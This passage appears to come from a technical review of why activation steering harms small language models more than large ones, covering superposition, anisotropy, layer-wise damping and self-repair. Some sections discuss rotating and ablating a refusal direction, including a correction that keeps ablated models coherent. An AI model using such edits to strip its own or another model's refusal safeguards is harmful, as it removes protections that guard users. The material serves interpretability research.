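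The second row reflects a limit that Shi and colleagues describe. A single linear map can recover every possible combination of active features only if the width grows almost as fast as the square of the number active. If models had to meet that standard, $k$ could grow only about as fast as $\sqrt d$, and the wider model would keep part of its advantage. Methods that search for the sparsest explanation of an activation need a width only roughly proportional to $k$, so $k$ could grow roughly in proportion to $d$, as in the third row. A transformer's blocks combine linear maps with nonlinear steps, so neither limit clearly applies.

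### Theories of width and density

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, used a version of the toy network to explain why wider models predict text better. When the network represented all its features in superposition, the main ones typically overlapped by about $1/\sqrt d$. Errors depend on the squared overlap, so the theory predicts that the part of the loss (prediction error) that comes from overlap falls as $1/d$.

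They then fitted the losses of models from four open families, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, and found that the part of the loss that depends on model size falls as $1/d^{0.91 \pm 0.04}$, where $d$ is the model's width. Doubling the width reduces this part by about 47%, compared with 50% in the theory.

The agreement is good, but it doesn't establish how $k$ changes with width. Larger models in these families are also deeper, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that processing in the layers also contributes to the loss. They measured overlaps only in the output matrix, which holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. These overlaps roughly followed the prediction, though the data were noisy, and random vectors would follow it too. A family's vocabulary hardly grows with the width of its models, so treating tokens as features largely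 fixes the number of features in advance.

Their data on token frequencies suggest one reason why $k$ might grow slowly. A token's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, so the tenth most common token appears about a tenth as often as the most common one. If features followed this rule, a model that expanded from one million features to ten million would add mostly rare ones, and its average number of active features would rise by only about 16%. The wider model would then keep nearly all of its advantage, but token frequencies may be a poor guide to the frequencies of abstract features.

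Guo and colleagues found that density can change in either direction as a network gets wider. They trained toy networks with 10,000 equally common features, of which 50 were active on average. Below a critical width, the network represented only some of the features and gave the others vectors of almost zero length. Above it, the network represented them all. The critical width grows as

$$k\,\ln\frac{n}{k},$$

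up to a constant factor, where $n$ is the total number of features. A text with twice as many active features therefore requires almost twice the width.

The number of features per dimension peaked near the transition. A network well below the critical width uses extra dimensions to add features, which can raise this number and could increase interference. A network above that width has no features left to add, so extra dimensions lower the number and reduce interference. Liu and colleagues found that all tokens have vectors well above zero length, which suggests that the models represent their full vocabulary. But the world contains many more properties than a vocabulary has tokens, so language models may still be adding features as they grow.

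In *On Implications of Scaling Laws on Feature Superposition*, Katta (2024) uses scaling laws to argue that a wider model can pack features more densely than a narrower one with the same number of parameters. Katta compares two such models, one twice as wide as the other but with a quarter of the layers. Earlier experiments had found that such changes in shape barely affect performance. If equal performance means that both models learn the same features, and each feature belongs to one layer, the wider model must fit four times as many features into each layer. It has only twice the width, so it holds twice as many features per dimension.

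Katta concludes that either superposition is an incomplete theory or the two models don't learn the same features. The calculation assumes that models divide their features among layers, which is doubtful in a transformer because the residual stream carries features from layer to layer. If the assumption held and the total number of features grew with the number of parameters, the number in each layer would grow as $d^2$. The last row of the table shows this case, in which *larger* models have more interference if the added features are as common as the old ones.

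### Overlap in open models

Guha measured the overlap between token embeddings, which is related to crowding, in dozens of open models. A token's embedding is the vector that enters the first layer. For each model, Guha calculated the cosine similarities between all pairs of embeddings and used the mean plus two standard deviations as a threshold for acceptable overlap between unrelated tokens. The thresholds fell into two groups, above 0.2 and below 0.1.

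The table sets these thresholds beside the mathematics scores that Dang and Ngo measured under full rotation.

| Model | Width | Overlap threshold | Mathematics score under full rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,048 | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3,072 | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 0.06 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1,536 | 0.26 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 2,048 | 0.21 | 0.00 |
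| Qwen2.5-7B | 3,584 | 0.08 | 0.81 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2,304 | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 3,584 | 0.40 | 0.00 |

The two models with low thresholds kept the highest scores. Overlap between features is also consistent with the collapse of Gemma-2-9B, which size alone does not explain. However, Vu and Nguyen found that the same model stayed coherent at every angle they tested, which contradicts the overlap explanation.

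Tied embeddings, where a model uses one matrix for both input and output tokens, could also explain the pattern. Almost all the models with high thresholds have them, whereas most of the others use two matrices. The average similarity in the high group is well above zero, which means that the embeddings share a direction. This property, called anisotropy, can occur without any shortage of dimensions. Width alone should make the overlap in Qwen2.5-3B about 1.3 times that in Qwen2.5-7B, but Guha's thresholds for the two models differ by a factor of 2.8.

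Testing two unusual models would help separate the effects of overlap and size. TinyLlama has 1.1 billion parameters but a threshold of 0.06, while GPT-OSS-120B has a threshold of 0.23. If embedding overlap causes fragility, TinyLlama should tolerate rotation well for its size and GPT-OSS-120B should tolerate it badly.

### The random-plane control

Vu and Nguyen inferred interference partly from Qwen2.5-3B's loss of accuracy on the benchmarks. They attributed this loss to a competing feature in the steering plane, but they did not identify the feature or measure the interference.

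They also argue that rotation limits interference because it changes only two dimensions. This offers less protection than it seems to when features are in superposition, because most features have a small component in any given plane, so an edit within the plane changes their readings too. The size of the change depends on how far the activation moves and how much each feature overlaps with the direction of that movement.

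The random-plane control comes closer to a test. If the only problem were features crowded around the refusal plane, adaptive rotation in a random plane should be harmless, but Qwen2.5-3B also broke down under that rotation.

That the other five models passed is weak evidence that they are robust, because the edit was probably small. A random plane contains a typical share of only $\sqrt{2/d}$ of an activation's length. Even a half turn, which moves the activation by twice its in-plane part, would usually change it by just

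$$2\sqrt{\frac{2}{d}},$$

or 6% of its length in Qwen2.5-3B and 4% in Qwen2.5-14B. The refusal plane was chosen to contain directions that matter for the prompts, so it probably holds a larger share. Llama-3.2-3B may have passed the random-plane test simply because the edit was too small. The control also scored only refusal, and text can lose quality while still containing a refusal phrase.

The narrower model receives the larger edit in this control, so a difference between models would not by itself prove that they differ in tolerance. A better control would move every model's activations by the same fraction of their length, use many random planes and rate the coherence of the answers.

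A second version of the control combined the refusal direction with one random direction. Steering became weaker and less smooth in most models, but Qwen2.5-7B remained easy to steer. Llama-3.2-3B also responded clearly, though the range of angles that produced refusals shifted. This suggests that the second axis affects how well steering works, but the results show no clear pattern by model size.

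### Off-target effects at different sizes

Toy networks offer some indirect evidence that networks are more fragile when they store more features in the same space. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, trained networks to store 100 features in 20 dimensions, using inputs with small changes chosen to cause the largest possible errors. These networks stored fewer features than normally trained ones. When Elimadi made 70 of the features much weaker than the other 30, the networks dropped exactly those 70. A perturbation of a given size should also disturb weak features most relative to their strength. But Elimadi perturbed inputs rather than internal activations and did not test language models.

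The most direct evidence comes from Kozlowski and Boutyline's *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026). They built 32 steering vectors from pairs of opposites, such as beautiful and ugly or soft and hard, and applied them to the activations of 360 words. They then asked the model which of two opposites it associated with each word. Steering "piano" towards beautiful, for example, might also make the model more likely to call it soft.

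The main comparison used Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-70B, both at a relative strength of 0.33. In both models, the effect on an unintended scale followed the cosine similarity between its vector and the steering vector. Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-32B gave similar results.

The unintended effects were much smaller in the 70B Llama model than in the 3B model, as the crowding explanation predicts. But the intended effects were also about ten times smaller. Kozlowski and Boutyline therefore attribute the difference mainly to the larger model's resistance to steering, and much less to its features being more independent. Steering the 70B model strongly enough to match the 3B model's intended effects might also bring back the unintended ones.

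The two models were steered at different relative depths, 30% of the way through the 3B model and halfway through the 70B model. The tenfold gap is also in percentage points, which can exaggerate a difference if one model starts out more certain of its answers. In Qwen3-1.7B, many unintended effects looked close to zero for this reason, and that cluster disappeared when the researchers measured changes in logits, the scores from which a model calculates its probabilities.

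The vectors overlapped somewhat less in the larger model. Three common directions accounted for more than 45% of the variation among the 32 vectors in the 3B model and more than 33% in the 70B model, compared with about 9% for perpendicular vectors. If the vectors are equally long, these shares imply typical cosines between pairs of at least 0.22 and 0.15. Random directions in activation spaces of the same widths would have typical cosines of 0.018 and 0.011.

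This overlap is therefore at least ten times what chance would produce, and much of it reflects meaning. The similarities between vectors closely matched the correlations between human ratings on the same scales. Greater width might reduce accidental overlap, but it need not separate beauty from softness if people associate the two. The formula $c\sqrt{k/d}$ therefore underestimates the disturbance to related features and overestimates how much of it extra width would remove.

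Studies of individual features could separate the two kinds of overlap, but they have not yet isolated the effect of model size. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) examines the side effects of steering features found by sparse autoencoders in several models, including GPT-2-small. The type of autoencoder changes along with the model, so either could explain a difference in side effects. Shi and colleagues also warn that an autoencoder can split one of the network's features into several, which makes it hard to compare the number of active features across models.

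A useful test of the crowding explanation would be to steer several models from one family until each showed the same intended effect, then compare how much unrelated features changed. If crowding is the cause, those features should change more in the smaller models. The smaller models would simply be more sensitive to steering if the unrelated features changed by the same amount in every model.

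## Anisotropy of activations

Activations from unrelated texts often point in similar directions, which is called anisotropy. In a strongly anisotropic model, much of an activation's length comes from a component that all tokens share, which carries no information about any particular token. An intervention scaled to the whole length is therefore larger, relative to the part that distinguishes tokens, than its nominal strength suggests. If small models were more anisotropic than large ones, interventions of equal relative strength would disrupt them more. The available measurements don't show such a trend in the middle layers, where researchers usually steer, but they don't cover the models that collapsed most clearly.

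### The shared mean

The usual measure of anisotropy is the average cosine similarity. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Why do small language models underperform?*, compute it over all pairs in a sample of $n$ activations:

$$A = \frac{1}{n^2-n}\sum_{i\neq j}\frac{h_i^{\top}h_j}{\|h_i\|\,\|h_j\|}.$$

It is near 0 if the activations point in all directions evenly, and 1 if they all point the same way.

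To see where a high value comes from, write each activation as the mean of the whole sample plus a varying part, $h_i = m + r_i$. The varying parts average to zero, so the average dot product between two different activations is about $\|m\|^2$. If all activations have roughly the same length $\|h\|$, dividing by $\|h\|^2$ gives the average cosine:

$$A \approx \frac{\|m\|^2}{\|h\|^2}.$$

Anisotropy is roughly the mean's share of the squared norm. At $A = 0.75$, the mean has 87% of an activation's typical length and the varying part has 50%. The squares of these lengths add up to the whole squared length because the two parts are perpendicular on average.

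Cao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse and Blessing of Mean Bias in FP4-Quantized LLM Training*, tracked the square root of this share in Qwen3-0.6B. It generally rose during training, most in the early and middle layers. A model's anisotropy thus depends on both its design and how long it has trained.

### The effective dose

A steering vector computed as a difference in means is free of the shared mean, since $m$ is in both averages and cancels. Anisotropy therefore need not spoil the vector, but it does change what a given strength amounts to. A push of relative strength $c$ has length $c\,\|h\|$, while the varying part of the activation has a typical length of only $\sqrt{1-A}\,\|h\|$. Relative to the part that distinguishes one token from another, the dose is

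$$c_{\text{eff}} = \frac{c}{\sqrt{1-A}}.$$

In *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) measured the anisotropy of text activations in the middle layers of three models that generate both text and images. The last two columns below show the results of applying the formula to their values.

| Model | $A$ | Multiplier | Effective dose at $c = 0.2$ |
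|---|---|---|---|
| Emu3.5 (34B) | 0.36 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| Liquid (7B) | 0.51 | 1.43 | 0.29 |
| UniAR (8B) | 0.75 | 2.00 | 0.40 |

At the same relative strength, UniAR receives 1.6 times the effective dose that Emu3.5 does. Increasing the strength 1.75-fold made Llama-3.1-8B collapse, so a difference in anisotropy of this size could have a large effect.

The multiplier grows without limit as $A$ approaches 1. *Lost in State Space* (2026) reports an average cosine of 0.9999 for the internal states of Mamba-130M, which would mean a multiplier of 100. However, Mamba is not a transformer, and these states are not residual stream activations.

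The formula assumes that the damage depends on the size of the push relative to the varying part of the activation. This is reasonable because a constant component can't help a model tell tokens apart, so the weights must be large enough to pick up the varying part after normalization has scaled down the whole activation. Those weights amplify a push just as much. The assumption still needs a direct test, because later layers may be less sensitive to the steering direction than to the directions in which activations normally vary.

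Anisotropy also raises the estimate of interference between features. With no shared mean, a push of $c = 0.35$ increased the natural noise by 6%. If the active features make up only the varying part of the activation, the same push multiplies the noise by $\sqrt{1 + c^2/(1-A)}$, a 22% increase at $A = 0.75$.

Relative strength, the standard correction for differences in norm, can therefore introduce its own error. A raw difference in means leaves out the component that all activations share, so it tends to be shorter relative to the norm in a more anisotropic model. Using the vector at its raw length partly adjusts for anisotropy, and rescaling it to a fraction of the full norm removes that adjustment. The raw vectors that Wu and colleagues computed for five Qwen3 models ranged from 12% to 27% of the activation norm, and anisotropy could explain part of that range. Scaling the vector in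 proportion to $\|h - m\|$, the activation's distance from the mean activation, instead of $\|h\|$ would correct for both norm and anisotropy.

### Overlap with the shared direction

Anisotropy can also cause damage if the steering vector points partly along the mean. If the cosine between the two is $s$, every activation has a component of about $s\sqrt{A}\,\|h\|$ along the vector, whatever the text is about, and directional ablation removes it from every token. With $s = 0.3$ and $A = 0.75$, that component is 26% of the activation's length, or about half the length of its varying part.

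Rotation can do more harm. If the steering plane contains the same 30% of the mean, a half turn moves each activation by twice that component, or 52% of the activation's length, which is slightly more than the entire varying part. Neither Vu and Nguyen nor Dang and Ngo report how much their planes overlap with the mean.

Ablation has a simple remedy, which is to measure the component from a typical activation $\mu$ instead of from zero:

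$$h' = h - \hat v^{\top}(h-\mu)\,\hat v.$$

*Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose, 2024) reports that plain ablation made one recurrent language model write nonsense, while ablation corrected in this way kept its text coherent.

Sometimes a few entries of the activation account for most of the overlap. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) splits the cosine similarity into the contributions of individual dimensions and finds that a few "rogue" dimensions dominate it. If activations have 2,000 entries, of which 1,999 vary randomly around zero with a typical size of 1 and one is always 50, the constant entry contributes 2,500 to a squared norm of about 4,500, so $A$ is about 0.56. Deleting that entry would bring $A$ close to zero.

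Such outlier dimensions may largely reflect large entries in the shared mean vector. Cao and colleagues examined the largest 0.1% of activation entries in deep layers of Qwen3-0.6B. Early in training, most of these entries came from the part of the activation that varies around the mean, but late in training the mean accounted for a median of about 95% of their squared size. A steering vector with a sizeable entry in one of these dimensions changes a value that the model may use as a constant.

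Overlap with the mean does not explain why Qwen2.5-3B broke down under rotation in a random plane, because such a plane contains very little of any particular direction. The effective dose is also unlikely to explain it. A half turn typically moved the model's activations by about 6% of their length, which would equal even half the varying part only if $A$ were about 0.98.

### How the measurement changes the value

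Researchers often centre activations by subtracting a mean before they compute cosines. Zeng and colleagues subtracted the midpoint between the text and image means, and the cosines for text fell from 0.75 to 0.17 in UniAR, from 0.36 to 0.15 in Emu3.5 and from 0.51 to 0.09 in Liquid. Subtracting the text mean itself would have brought these cosines close to zero almost by definition, so a low value after centring is not evidence that a model was free of anisotropy before centring.

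These activations came from short template sentences such as "a person is happy", and the shared wording probably raised the cosines. More varied text might give lower values, so a comparison of model sizes needs the same text for every model.

Some studies use a different measure, the share of all the activations' squared length that lies along the single most dominant direction. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, prove that one very long activation is enough to push this share towards 1. Suppose a text has 100 tokens whose activations are all perpendicular, the first with a norm of 1,000 and the others with a norm of 10. The share is

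$$\frac{1{,}000^2}{1{,}000^2 + 99\times 10^2} \approx 0.99,$$

yet the average cosine is zero.

Real models behave much like this example. In models from 410 million to 120 billion parameters, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that one direction dominated the middle layers when the first token's activation became very large. In Llama 3 8B, removing the MLP output that enlarges this activation largely reversed the effect. High values on this measure are therefore weak evidence about the tokens that steering is meant to affect. Average cosine, preferably calculated without the first token, is the better measure for the effective dose.

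### Disputed causes

According to an older explanation, anisotropy comes from rare tokens. Each training step lowers the probability of every token that did not come next. Tokens that almost never come next repeatedly receive nearly the same correction, so their vectors drift in the same direction.

Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, tested this explanation on models that should not be anisotropic if it is correct. Models that read and predict single characters or bytes were also anisotropic, some more so than ordinary language models. In speech models, the average cosine similarity was at least 0.2 in every layer. Most of the image transformers they tested also had anisotropic layers, but most of the convolutional image networks were isotropic.

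They propose that anisotropy helps attention focus on a few tokens. An attention block compares a "query" vector from one token with "key" vectors from the others, and tokens whose keys have a larger dot product with the query receive more attention. When they added the same vector to all inputs of an untrained transformer block, attention became more concentrated as that vector grew. During the training of a BERT model, the average query and the average key came to point in the same or opposite directions while attention became more concentrated.

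The alignment of these averages can't sharpen attention by itself, because adding a constant to all of a query's scores doesn't change its attention weights. The individual keys must also vary along the average query's direction, so that most queries favour the same few tokens. Godey and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence shows a correlation but doesn't establish the cause.

Machina and Mercer (2024), in *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers*, find that the large Pythia models have isotropic embedding spaces, which is a counterexample to the claim that anisotropy is unavoidable in transformers. They conclude that training adjusts the final normalization layer of these models towards isotropy.

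The papers may disagree less than their titles suggest. In their study of small language models, Godey and colleagues also found that the last layer of the larger Pythia models was nearly isotropic, but most layers of the models they tested were anisotropic to some extent at every size. The two findings can both be true if the isotropy Machina and Mercer describe arises at the end of the network. The final layer's isotropy matters little for steering in the middle layers.

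Token frequency probably still contributes to anisotropy. In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) followed token embeddings through training and found that frequent tokens stayed closer to their average position. The correlation between distance from that position and log frequency was about −0.5 in Pythia and SmolLM2. It was −0.2 and 0.1 in two EuroBERT models, which were trained on a different task and on data that balanced languages more evenly. Training updates were also unusually strong along a few directions estimated from the activations, which could reinforce directions that already dominate.

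None of these explanations clearly predicts that anisotropy will fall as models grow, because large models also need focused attention and learn from the same uneven word frequencies.

### Anisotropy and model size

The best comparison of model sizes within families comes from Godey and colleagues, who measured average cosine similarity at each layer in several sizes of GPT-2, OPT, Pythia and Gemma. They report a clear size difference only in the last layer of Pythia, where the models with up to 160 million parameters were highly anisotropic and the larger ones were nearly isotropic. In the small models, anisotropy rose sharply late in training, at about the point where their predictions began to get worse.

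They link this decline to model widths below about 1,000 dimensions, which leave the output step too small to represent the range of next-token probabilities that language requires. That limit can't explain why the 1B to 3B models collapsed under rotation, because even Qwen2.5-1.5B is 1,536 dimensions wide and the rotation started long before the last layer.

Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, found that activations share an offset in every layer of all four GPT-2 sizes. In the two largest models, the offset started small and grew over the first few layers, so a comparison at one early layer could wrongly suggest that larger models are less anisotropic. GPT-J-6B and GPT-NeoX-20B were substantially anisotropic, while Llama 2 was much less so at both 7B and 13B, which suggests that model family matters more than size.

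Among the three image-and-text models, the 34B model had the lowest anisotropy, which seems to suggest the opposite trend. But each model comes from a different family, and anisotropy differs more between the 7B and 8B models than between the 7B and 34B models.

The effective-dose formula gives an idea of how large a size difference would have to be. Suppose two models collapse at the same effective dose, but the smaller one collapses at half the relative strength. Then

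$$1 - A_{\text{small}} = \frac{1 - A_{\text{large}}}{4}.$$

If the larger model has $A = 0.5$, the smaller one must have $A = 0.875$. A gap that wide would be easy to detect at matched depth. None of these studies reports one in the middle layers, but none gives average cosines for several sizes of Qwen2.5 or Llama 3 either. In those two families, the smaller models' token embeddings share a direction more strongly, as Guha's thresholds implied, but this could weaken or strengthen by the layers where steering is applied.

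### Centring, whitening and the missing experiment

Centring clearly improves steering vectors built from a single set of examples. The average activation over a set of fantasy stories contains the shared mean and whatever is specific to fantasy. Jorgensen and colleagues computed such averages for fantasy, science fiction and sports stories in GPT-2 XL and checked which words each vector favoured. Without centring, all three favoured the same words, including "unthinkable", "enormous" and "massive". After they subtracted the average activation for general text, the fantasy vector favoured "enchanted" and the sports vector "victorious".

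They also steered GPT-J-6B with vectors for six simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital. At layer 15, centring raised accuracy from 29.2% to 45.7%. Differences in anisotropy between layers did not seem to predict where centring helped most. The experiment measured the steering effect rather than tolerance. Centring also would not change a difference-in-means vector, because the subtraction already removes the shared mean.

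Whitening goes further than centring by rescaling activations so that they vary equally in every direction. Marshall and colleagues tried LEACE, a concept-erasure method that uses whitening, and found that it often worsened their control over the behaviour. They did not test whether it let a model tolerate stronger edits.

Low-precision training offers an indirect parallel, because rounding numbers to 4 bits also disturbs activations. The largest entries determine how coarse the rounding is. If the shared mean produces those entries, the rounding error is large relative to the varying part, as a steering vector scaled to the full norm would be. Cao and colleagues rounded the mean and the varying part separately while training Qwen3-0.6B. The final loss was 1.19% above that of full 16-bit training, compared with 2.05% for a rival method that leaves the mean in place. This suggests that a shared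 mean can make a small model more vulnerable to a disturbance, but rounding errors during training are very different from a steering vector added afterwards.

No study seems to have measured anisotropy, model size and steering damage together. Zeng and colleagues come close. They raised the steering strength in each of three models until the output broke down, which happened near 100 for UniAR, the most anisotropic model, and near 25 for the other two. These strengths are in raw units, so without the activation norms we can't tell which model tolerated steering best.

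In the missing experiment, researchers would measure anisotropy $A$ in several sizes of Qwen2.5 or Llama 3, at matched relative depths on the same varied text, with and without the outlier dimensions. They would then increase the steering strength $c$ in each model until coherence fell to a fixed limit. If anisotropy explains the size effect, the models should reach that limit at different values of $c$ but similar values of $c/\sqrt{1-A}$. Repeating the test after removing the steering vector's component along the mean activation, and rescaling the vector to its original length, would show how much of the damage comes from its overlap with the mean.

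Researchers could hold model size constant by steering early and late training checkpoints of one small model. Because the shared mean grows during training, they could see whether the model's tolerance falls as $A$ rises. Other properties also change during training, so they would need to check whether the loss of tolerance follows the effective-dose formula.

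## How later layers absorb a disturbance

An edit at layer 10 of a 28-layer model passes through 18 more layers before the output, and those layers can shrink or enlarge the disturbance. If they shrink it less in small models, an edit of the same size would harm small models more, regardless of their norms, feature overlap or anisotropy. The evidence on whether they do is divided. Experiments that blend activations from two prompts suggest that larger models damp moderate disturbances better, while experiments that remove attention heads show more compensation in smaller models.

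A model can recover from a disturbance passively or actively. Passive damping happens inside the network while it computes a single token. Active correction happens when the model, which reads its own earlier words as input, writes "wait, that's not right" and restarts an answer that steering made go wrong.

### Damping from layer to layer

Suppose an edit changes an activation $h$ by $\delta$. The next layer adds an output $f$ that depends on its input, so the difference after that layer is

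$$\delta' = \delta + f(h+\delta) - f(h).$$

If the layer's output stays the same, $\delta$ passes through intact. If the change in output points against $\delta$, the layer cancels part of the disturbance, and if it points along $\delta$, the layer amplifies it. Small effects compound, so over 18 layers a loss of 5% per layer leaves 40% of the original disturbance, while a gain of 5% per layer makes it 2.4 times as large.

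Lawson and colleagues found that activations at adjacent layers are more alike in larger Pythia models, so each layer changes the residual stream less. Each layer may then also do less to cancel a disturbance, which means that having more layers does not necessarily increase the total damping.

In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) measured damping directly in Llama-3.1-8B. They added a concept vector to one sentence's tokens and compared the activations with those from a normal run. Over the following layers, the difference along the added vector decayed roughly exponentially, and the cosine similarity between the two runs returned towards 1. Growth of the residual stream can't explain this decay, because they measured the difference in absolute length.

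A disturbance can fade along its own direction and still affect the model's answer. When the researchers asked the model which of ten sentences had received the vector, it chose correctly up to 88% of the time for edits at early layers, against 10% by chance. Hahami and colleagues tested only one model, so their result doesn't show whether damping depends on model size.

Disturbances can also grow in later layers. *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* (Labiosa, Buff and colleagues, 2026) compares each layer's activations for text with surface errors, such as typos, with those for clean text. In Phi-3.5 and Gemma-2-9B, the difference spiked and later layers suppressed it. In Llama-3, Mistral and Qwen2.5-7B, it accumulated towards the end of the network. This accumulation became steadily stronger from the 1.5B to the 14B Qwen2.5 model, whereas better damping in larger models would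 have made it weaker.

However, a large difference is not necessarily harmful. In the two models that allowed the comparison, restoring the clean activations tended to recover the prediction least at the layers with the largest differences. A typo is also a real change in the input, unlike a vector that the model never encountered in training.

### Stable regions

In trained models, the response depends on the size of the disturbance, as the formula for $\delta'$ allows. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) reports regions of activation space within which small changes hardly alter the output, although a small change at the boundary of a region alters it a great deal.

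Their method moves one activation gradually towards another. They ran two prompts through a model and recorded the activations $A$ and $B$ at the last token after the first layer. They then ran the first prompt again with its activation replaced by the blend $A + \alpha(B-A)$, at 50 values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. If $F(X)$ is the model's final activation when the patched activation is $X$, the change in output is

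$$d(\alpha) = \|F(A) - F(A+\alpha(B-A))\|.$$

Dividing by $d(1)$ gives a curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model that responded in proportion to the edit would produce a straight line with slope 1.

In Qwen2-0.5B, pairs of prompts with very different continuations produced a flat stretch, a sharp jump and another flat stretch. In one such pair, "The house at the end of the street was" was followed by either "very" or "in". Pairs with similar meanings, such as a cloud of "mist" and a cloud of "dust", produced nearly straight lines, which suggests that both activations lay within one region.

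To compare model sizes, the team tested OLMo at 1B and 7B and Qwen2 at 0.5B, 1.5B and 7B on 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts sampled from English books. In both families, the median curve was flatter at the ends and steeper in the middle for larger models. Training had a similar effect. Randomly initialized OLMo models gave almost straight lines, and the jump in the middle sharpened as training went on. This sharpening levelled off earlier in the 1B model than in the 7B one.

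Depth alone can't explain the difference between the smaller and larger models. OLMo-7B has 32 layers and OLMo-1B has 16, but Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2-7B both have 28. Qwen2-7B is wider, with 3,584 dimensions compared with 1,536. The three smaller models also have tied embeddings, unlike the two 7B models. Width, training and tied embeddings all remain possible explanations.

A median curve can sharpen either because the boundaries themselves sharpen or because the model develops more regions, so that more pairs of prompts have a boundary between them. To look for both, Janiak and colleagues mapped two-dimensional slices of activation space in OLMo-7B at several points in training. The boundaries clearly sharpened, and there were hints in some slices that existing regions were splitting. In the larger Qwen2 models, the contrast between similar and dissimilar prompts was also weaker, perhaps because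 more capable models distinguish "mist" from "dust" more precisely. If larger models divide the space more finely, some pushes could reach a boundary sooner than in a small model.

### Later tests and the Gemma exception

Janiak and colleagues mention in passing that they saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, have since found flat stretches in Gemma-2-9B and in five other models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. A lack of stable regions therefore probably doesn't help explain why Gemma-2-9B collapsed under Dang and Ngo's rotation.

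A blend of two equally long, perpendicular activations has only 71% of the original length at the midpoint, which makes the outputs of later layers count for more. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim avoided this shortening by rotating the activation at layer 2 towards a chosen direction while holding its length constant. They measured the change at the second-to-last layer and still found flat stretches, so the flat stretches don't depend on the shortening. The two methods differ enough that the Gemma discrepancy could still be real for blends of prompts.

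The width of the flat stretch depended on direction. The models responded more to differences between matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", than to mixtures of two such directions. The researchers summarized this preference with an exponent $p$, which is 2 if mixtures have no disadvantage. For two equally sensitive directions, an even mixture must go further than either one alone by a factor of

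$$2^{\,1/2-1/p},$$

where distance is the sine of the rotation angle. They measured $p \approx 2.3$, which gives a factor of 1.05. The preference for features is consistent but small.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim interpret the flat stretches as error correction, in which later layers suppress interference between crowded features and let real features through. A network that corrects errors this way would suppress a good steering vector less than it suppresses noise. They acknowledge that the flat stretches could instead reflect a general robustness produced by training. They did not test for a trend with model size, and only one of their six models, Qwen3-1.7B, is small.

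### What sharper boundaries would mean for steering

The table compares two invented S-shaped curves with the same midpoint, one with a maximum slope of 2 and the other with a maximum slope of 5. Each cell gives the change in output as a share of the total.

| Position between the two activations | Gentle boundary | Sharp boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8% | under 1% |
| 0.3 | 17% | 2% |
| 0.4 | 31% | 12% |
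| 0.6 | 69% | 88% |
| 0.7 | 83% | 98% |

If larger models have sharper boundaries, a moderate edit should change their output less, and a slightly stronger one should change it abruptly. That would explain both why larger models tolerate moderate edits better and why those edits steer them less. It would also fit the narrowing usable range in Gemma 3, since an abrupt change leaves few strengths between those that have no effect and those that have too much.

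This is an inference from a rather different experiment. Janiak and colleagues replaced one activation at one position, so attention could still draw on the intact activations of earlier tokens, while most steering changes the activations at every token. The endpoint $B$ was also a natural activation, so a model that crossed the boundary produced a sensible continuation of another prompt. Strong steering can push activations to values that don't lead to any sensible continuation.

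Flat stretches in the response become more pronounced with more layers between the edit and the measurement. When Janiak and colleagues edited Qwen2-1.5B after layer 7 instead of layer 1, the jump remained but was smoother. Steering halfway through a network leaves even fewer layers to flatten the response.

A direct test would add a push of the same relative strength to every token in several models of different sizes from one family, then plot the change in output against that strength. If the boundaries matter, the larger models' curves should stay flat for longer and then rise more steeply. If their curves rise later but no more steeply, lower sensitivity alone could explain the difference.

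### Self-repair

Later layers can also compensate for a missing part. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) replaced the output of one attention layer in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family with that layer's output for other prompts. A later attention layer then contributed more to the answer. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the most likely token, also lowered it less. The model compensated even though its training did not use dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network.

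Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that later layers also tend to compensate when they disrupted single attention heads, the parallel units within an attention block. This happened in several model families and sizes on ordinary training text. On average the repair was incomplete, and it varied so much between tokens that disrupting a useful head sometimes improved the prediction.

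Much of this repair may be a by-product. Suppose one head raises a token's score by 1 and a later neuron responds by lowering it by 0.7. Removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the score falls by only 0.3, even though no other component now does what the head did. Normalization also contributes, because removing a head's output usually shortens the final activation, and dividing by the smaller length enlarges what remains. Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of the repair to normalization.

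Normalization has the opposite effect in activation addition. Adding a perpendicular vector half as long as the activation lengthens the activation, so if nothing else changes, normalization shrinks the original components to $1/\sqrt{1.25} \approx 89\%$ of their former size. Experiments that remove components are therefore more relevant to directional ablation than to addition.

The best evidence on size comes from Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026). *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* tested six Pythia models on completing sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Certain attention heads retrieve the correct name, Mary. The score was the logit for Mary minus the logit for John. The researchers switched off enough of these heads to remove a contribution of about 0.8 to the score, then measured how far it actually fell.

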